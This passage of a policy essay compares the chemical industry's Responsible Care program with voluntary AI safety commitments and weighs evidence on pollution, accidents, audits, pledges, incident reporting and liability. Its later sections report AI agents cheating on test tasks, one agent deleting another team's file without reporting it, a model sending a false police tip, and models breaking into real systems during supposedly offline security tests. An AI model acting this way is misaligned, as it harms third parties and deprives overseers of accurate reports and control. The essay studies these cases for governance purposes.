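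Non-members did speed up more than members in all four rows, but that does not prove that the program failed. Non-members may have improved partly because of it, since members were expected under the codes to help suppliers and customers improve, and the program may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. The 1990 changes to the Clean Air Act could also have affected the two groups differently. The "before" period is the inventory's first three years, when the data were at their worst.

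### More pollution, by a second method

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized the fixed-effects result for depending on the few plants whose status changed. They also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

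They dealt with the selection effect by using instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if political pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, and researchers can use that plant's pollution to estimate the effect of membership.

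The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the difference equals about four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it clean up in Louisiana, which is doubtful for a large company with central engineering staff. The estimated effect also changed between versions of the paper. The early version found no reduction on average and, in several specifications, a 7 to 9 percent increase in air pollution per employee. The exact figure of 15.9 percent therefore deserves little weight. But neither version found the reduction that the program promised, and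 neither did King and Lenox.

### Fewer accidents, but how many fewer?

After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers set up a program modeled on Responsible Care. Nobody had yet tested whether Responsible Care reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) was the first study to do so. It covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or hospitalized at least three.

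In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants, according to a presentation of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* But members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with. To correct for this, the researchers used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that fell under strict air pollution rules. A firm that has to cut those emissions anyway can join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the equipment that cleans its exhaust is unlikely to prevent explosions.

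With this correction, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3 percent reduction. The second method, propensity score matching, pairs members' plants with outside plants that were about as likely to be members, based on their recorded characteristics. It gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which would be roughly 30 percent fewer than members would otherwise have had.

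The larger estimate implies that without the program, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year. The same method implies 6.70 for a subset of those accidents, the ones that involved process safety or broke OSHA rules related to the codes. A subset cannot be larger than the whole, so at least one of these figures is badly wrong. The results were also significant only at the 10 percent level, and the fall in fatal accidents was not significant.

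The smaller estimate is easier to believe, though matching cannot correct for unrecorded dangers. An effect of that size would still be worthwhile. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings at $180 million a year, but they value each accident at $26 million, the property damage found in studies of chemical and petrochemical accidents. That seems high for a count that includes any accident with one death or three hospitalizations.

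If the program did reduce accidents, the effect does not seem to have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995–2010 and found no significant difference between members and other plants. They suggest that the program helped mainly in its early years, or that other firms caught up.

### Why safety might improve when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what each improvement costs and earns a firm. Executives can prevent some accidents just by paying attention, and workers have an interest in cooperating. Fewer accidents also save the firm money on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and reducing emissions that no law restricts may earn the firm nothing.

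This argument is hard to reconcile with the state pollution-planning laws, under which plants did cut their releases, apparently because less waste saved them money. Perhaps members had already made the cheap cuts. Another possible explanation is the reputation commons. An explosion makes the national news and hurts every chemical firm, while a plant's routine emissions rarely do, so a program meant to protect the industry's name has more reason to prevent explosions than to cut emissions. The contrast may also come partly from the methods, since the accident estimates are uncertain.

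### Outside auditors

King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders" should administer explicit sanctions, because they would be unbiased and know enough to judge individual firms. These could be government regulators, as in the nuclear industry, where the safety regulator backed the operators' own association. They could also be independent certifiers, or journalists or campaign groups that publicize firms' performance.

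The ACC adopted part of this idea. In 2002 it approved third-party certification, in which an outside auditor checks that a firm follows the program's rules. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. The auditors visit headquarters and a selection of plants.

According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), government rules in 1988 required 13 percent of the activities in Responsible Care's original codes, and in 2002 they required 75 percent. This limited what membership could add, because firms outside the program now had to do most of the same things. Any effect of the program is therefore easiest to look for in the early 1990s, when the law required fewer of these activities.

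Two studies compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years. The accident result is weaker evidence than the emissions result, again because serious accidents are rare.

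Neither fully tests what King and Lenox proposed. The auditors check that a company has a management system and uses it to set and pursue its own goals. They do not hold plants to an emissions limit, so a dirty plant with a good system can pass.

### What members gained

Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation, at least among investors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other firms with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price within five days. The loss was 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the program began.

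The improvement came mainly from accidents at members' plants, which did less damage to other companies' shares than before. Members' own shares were no better protected than those of non-members, so companies could get the same benefit without joining. Barnett and King think communication is the likely reason for the improvement, because members gave thousands of plant tours and coordinated their response to emergencies. But they did not measure communication, and the EPA published its first national inventory of toxic releases only months before the program began, which may also have left investors with less to learn from each accident.

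Members may also have benefited in their dealings with regulators. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that they had fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, meaning inspections not triggered by a recent accident or complaint, and that these were possibly more lenient. Members were about as likely as other firms to be inspected for any reason. Sending inspectors elsewhere made sense if members were safer, but the accident studies give only weak evidence that they were. It is risky to assume so. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member of the Canadian program, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws.

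### The ACC's case

The ACC argues that members have a strong reason to keep improving. Its chief executive, Chris Jahn, told 3E, a company that sells information on chemical safety, that an incident at any firm in the industry, member or not, "gives us a black eye." He also said members must now demonstrate their practices to outside auditors, who have carried out more than 2,000 audits since 2004.

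In the latest figures, members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses reached a record low for the third year in a row and was more than 26 percent below its 2017 level, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026). The council says members are five times safer than manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall.

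These comparisons do not correct for selection effects, and members differ from other firms in size and products. They also rest on everyday injuries, the same kind of figure that misled BP's managers before the Texas City explosion. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a more relevant figure, a 24 percent fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process safety events. That is a real improvement if members have reported consistently. However, accidents at facilities in the EPA's prevention program were also falling for much of this period, so the figure doesn't show that members did better than other firms.

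The ACC reported in December 2025 that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had fallen by 6 percent since 2017 (*Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources*). Its October 2024 fact sheet had shown a 2 percent increase since 2017, which the ACC attributed to a 14 percent rise in the number of facilities reporting. The newer fact sheet does not give the number of facilities reporting, so it is unclear how much of the change came from cleaner plants.

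## How far does the comparison with AI companies hold?

Moritz von Knebel, in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, draws lessons for AI standards from the chemical industry's program. He thinks AI standards can start modest if companies revise them often, that liability and reputation can persuade firms to adopt them, and that the effort should focus on a few leading developers. He also reports much of the evidence against Responsible Care, including that its members showed slower improvement and that none were expelled.

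### The lessons and the chemical evidence

He favors starting modestly because firms may stay out if the first standards are too strict, and because peer pressure and changes of culture take time. Responsible Care's standards did start weak and become stricter, but the record does not show that the added strictness made plants safer. The outside audits that became mandatory in 2005 had no measurable effect, and if the program prevented accidents at all, it probably did so in the 1990s, when members graded themselves on a six-point scale.

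Von Knebel writes that the ACC let the program "go stale" in the late 1990s, and he quotes advice to review such programs every five to seven years. On that schedule, the first AI pledges, from 2023, would not yet be due for a review, though he expects AI standards to go stale faster.

His best example of a modest standard that led to something stronger is the Security Code, which the ACC added after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members had to sort their sites into four tiers of risk and assess how vulnerable each one was to attack. The federal government later used both ideas in its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, but Congress let that program lapse in July 2023.

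Reputation is a less reliable incentive than von Knebel suggests. Before launching Responsible Care in the United States, the chemical industry's trade association tested its messages in polls and focus groups, and found that a "commitment to improve performance" worked best. The program later protected the industry's share prices, but there was no sign that it cut pollution. Von Knebel also suggests that weak early standards may do less damage in AI because public perception matters less there. If that is true, reputation will also put less pressure on AI companies. Liability may work better. Some insurance brokers gave chemical firms discounts of up to 30 percent on environmental cover, depending on how fully the firms had implemented the program.

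He would focus on a few companies because only a few develop the most advanced AI, and he wants a particularly responsible one to lead. The large chemical firms that championed their industry's program included Dow and even Union Carbide. They led because they felt exposed to public anger, not because they were particularly responsible.

### From White House pledges to company frameworks

A voluntary AI commitment is a safety pledge or framework that an AI company adopts without a law requiring it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight such pledges to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The pledges included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on safety. The companies said they would keep the pledges until regulations on the same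 subjects came into force. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted at the time, in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, that the pledges might also forestall such regulation, as the Canadian chemical association had hoped its own program would.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organizations went further and agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks and potentially to halt development if they could not keep a model below them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*. Most of the large developers then published frameworks, which typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will have in place before a model gains those capabilities.

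Companies have since loosened some of their promises. In early 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but gave up that unilateral promise in the February 2026 version of its policy. The policy has moved toward disclosure instead and now has the company publish risk reports every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

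The frameworks are also no longer entirely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still decides most of what its framework requires, as under a management-based rule.

### Scoring the pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their coauthors.

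The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple, the last to sign, came bottom with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this pledge, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, which does not fit its own scores for individual companies.)

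A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may do more than it publishes. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Scores were highest on labeling AI-made audio and images, partly because companies with no audio or image models got those points automatically. The study therefore measures disclosure more than conduct, like the telephone surveys of Responsible Care facilities.

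Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. The gap looks like a selection effect rather than a result of membership. The Forum's members are the large developers whose products the pledges fit best, and its four founders set it up in the same month that they signed the pledges. Responsible Care had the opposite selection effect, because dirtier firms were more likely to join.

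### Feature by feature

| Feature | Responsible Care in the US | Voluntary AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 130 in 1990, 160 in 1996 | 16 signed the White House pledges |
| Shared reputation | Accidents lowered other firms' share prices | Plausible, but without comparable measurements |
| Who sets targets | The association writes the codes, and firms set their own goals within them | Each company writes its own framework |
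| Who checks | At first the firms themselves, later auditors they choose | The companies, and evaluators they give access |
| Penalties | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | None in the pledges, some under California law |
| Public data on outcomes | Mandatory reports of toxic releases | No mandatory inventory |

The small number of AI companies makes an industry program more likely to work, because a company that makes up a large part of its industry has less reason to free ride. AI companies also seem to share a reputation. When a model from Anthropic misbehaved in 2026, the Associated Press called it the latest example of AI models acting in unintended ways and mentioned OpenAI's problems in the same story. But one news report is weak evidence compared with the study of chemical firms' share prices.

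The row on targets is unfavorable to AI because an AI company can rewrite its own framework, and a rival's conduct gives it a reason to. A chemical company could ignore a code it disliked but could not rewrite it alone. Wildeford describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each fears falling behind if it alone is careful.

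Von Knebel notes that chemical firms could choose their own auditors, which limited how far outsiders trusted the results. Critics have raised similar doubts about the independence of AI evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has written a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator may also go easy on one model to keep its access to the next. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's way of admitting outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight. These arguments are about incentives and do not show that any particular evaluation was biased.

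### Measurement from outside

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish the results. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

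A company's membership in industry programs is weak evidence of how a given model behaves. Google signed the White House pledges and helped found the Frontier Model Forum, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent.

The tracker is better than the Toxics Release Inventory in one respect, because an outsider tests the models, whereas chemical plants estimate their own releases. But no law requires developers to take part or Gray Swan to continue. Coverage is also uneven. The tests on chemical and biological weapons include 54 models, while the cheating test includes 20. Some of the newest models have 8 results and others have 16. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes the tests harder for anyone else to check.

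The larger difference is that plants report what they released over a year of real operation, while the tracker reports what models did in constructed scenarios. It has no count of what they did when used by customers or inside the companies that built them. The inventory gave King and Lenox data on thousands of plants, and 20 models are too few for a comparable study of AI commitments.

### Giving notice when something goes wrong

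On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, and they found that it had gone into the spam file without reaching an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

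EPCRA requires a chemical plant to give notice immediately. Recent AI laws allow more time:

- California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours.
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay."

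The deadlines matter less than what triggers them. Under EPCRA, a plant must report a large enough chemical leak even if the wind carries it away from everyone. The California and EU laws mostly require reports of serious harm, although California's also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Probably neither law would have required a report of a false tip that ended up as spam. An AI rule closer to EPCRA's would require notice whenever a model acts on an outside system without permission, even if no one is hurt.

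Even that rule would not help if the company did not know about the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests that the company believed had no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

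Workers at Bhopal noticed the gas in the air, but an AI company may have to search for incidents to find them, so a duty to notify would need to come with a duty to monitor. Outside scrutiny may help, because Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while collecting material to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

### The nuclear precedent

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is a more hopeful model than Responsible Care. US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and rate each plant, and it shares the ratings with all the operators' chief executives but not with the public.

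The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down plants backs up the Institute's criticism. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the Institute had criticized the company that ran the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the Commission closed the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. The Institute then pressed the company's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. Private criticism seems to have worked much better after the regulator acted.

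In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager argue that industry groups were key to improving safety in both nuclear power and aviation, and that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could do the same for AI. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they do not expect the companies to manage alone. Wildeford also points to aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices became the basis of federal rules, but notes that this took decades.

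The nuclear model would be hard for AI companies to copy because they compete for the same customers. Most American utilities had regional monopolies when they founded the Institute, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. Oversight of nuclear power is also not always good. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

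### Can a court enforce a pledge?

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States. A person harmed by a company can sue it for negligence, and to decide whether the company took reasonable care, judges often look at what others in the industry do. If most AI developers test for a danger and one does not, the victim's lawyers can point to the difference. Wildeford makes the same argument and adds that a practice need not be universal to count as an industry best practice.

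The leading example in *Catastrophic Liability* is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. The case shows that a court can demand more than the industry's usual practice. It offers less support for the argument about pledges, because the court relied on the cost of the precaution and needed no promise from the owner. A company could lose such a case despite keeping its pledges, or win despite breaking one that had nothing to do with the harm.

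In 2024, the Center for AI Safety responded to enthusiasm for company frameworks by saying that they are unenforceable and that companies can violate them "without serious repercussions." A reader of its newsletter objected that a company that breaks its word may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders, and also looks untrustworthy to its own staff. The objection is fair, but these consequences mainly affect a company that breaks a pledge while it is still in force, and companies have found it easier to change the pledge first. California now requires developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, which slightly discourages such changes.

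Legal force can also weaken promises. Some Canadian chemical firms were reluctant to sign even a statement of good intentions because they feared it could have legal force. Wang and colleagues found several of the White House pledges, such as the one to "advance" privacy, too vague to judge with confidence. If courts give such documents more weight, companies' lawyers will have more reason to keep them vague.

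Another drawback of negligence law is that it usually applies only after someone has suffered harm. A large enough disaster could also cause more damage than the company could pay for. The United States caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents at the amount of insurance available to it, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

### What chemicals and AI do not share

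AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to Bhopal. The chemical measures followed thousands of deaths, and Congress would have found it much harder to pass EPCRA without Bhopal and Institute. AI companies, to their credit, made their pledges before any such event, but nobody knows whether they would keep them if doing so became expensive, or whether the pledges would satisfy the public after a disaster. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government have insurers put a price on hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

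Wildeford compares AI with the dam that failed at Austin, Pennsylvania, in 1911, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Regulators could learn from that failure because it was local. He fears that a failure of advanced AI could harm billions of people at once and leave no chance to improve the rules afterward. Not every AI accident would be like that, and the incidents of 2026 did little damage. But the chemical rules grew out of repeated accidents, each of which left most of the world unharmed, and a program that improves only after accidents is a bad fit for a risk that might not allow a second try.

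Much of chemical safety law also depends on location, including EPCRA's local committees and Seveso II's goal of keeping distance between plants and homes. A copy of an AI model can run anywhere and have effects far from the company that made it. Philadelphia's police had no more reason to prepare for Claude Haiku 4.5 than police in any other city, because the model was working on web pages picked at random.
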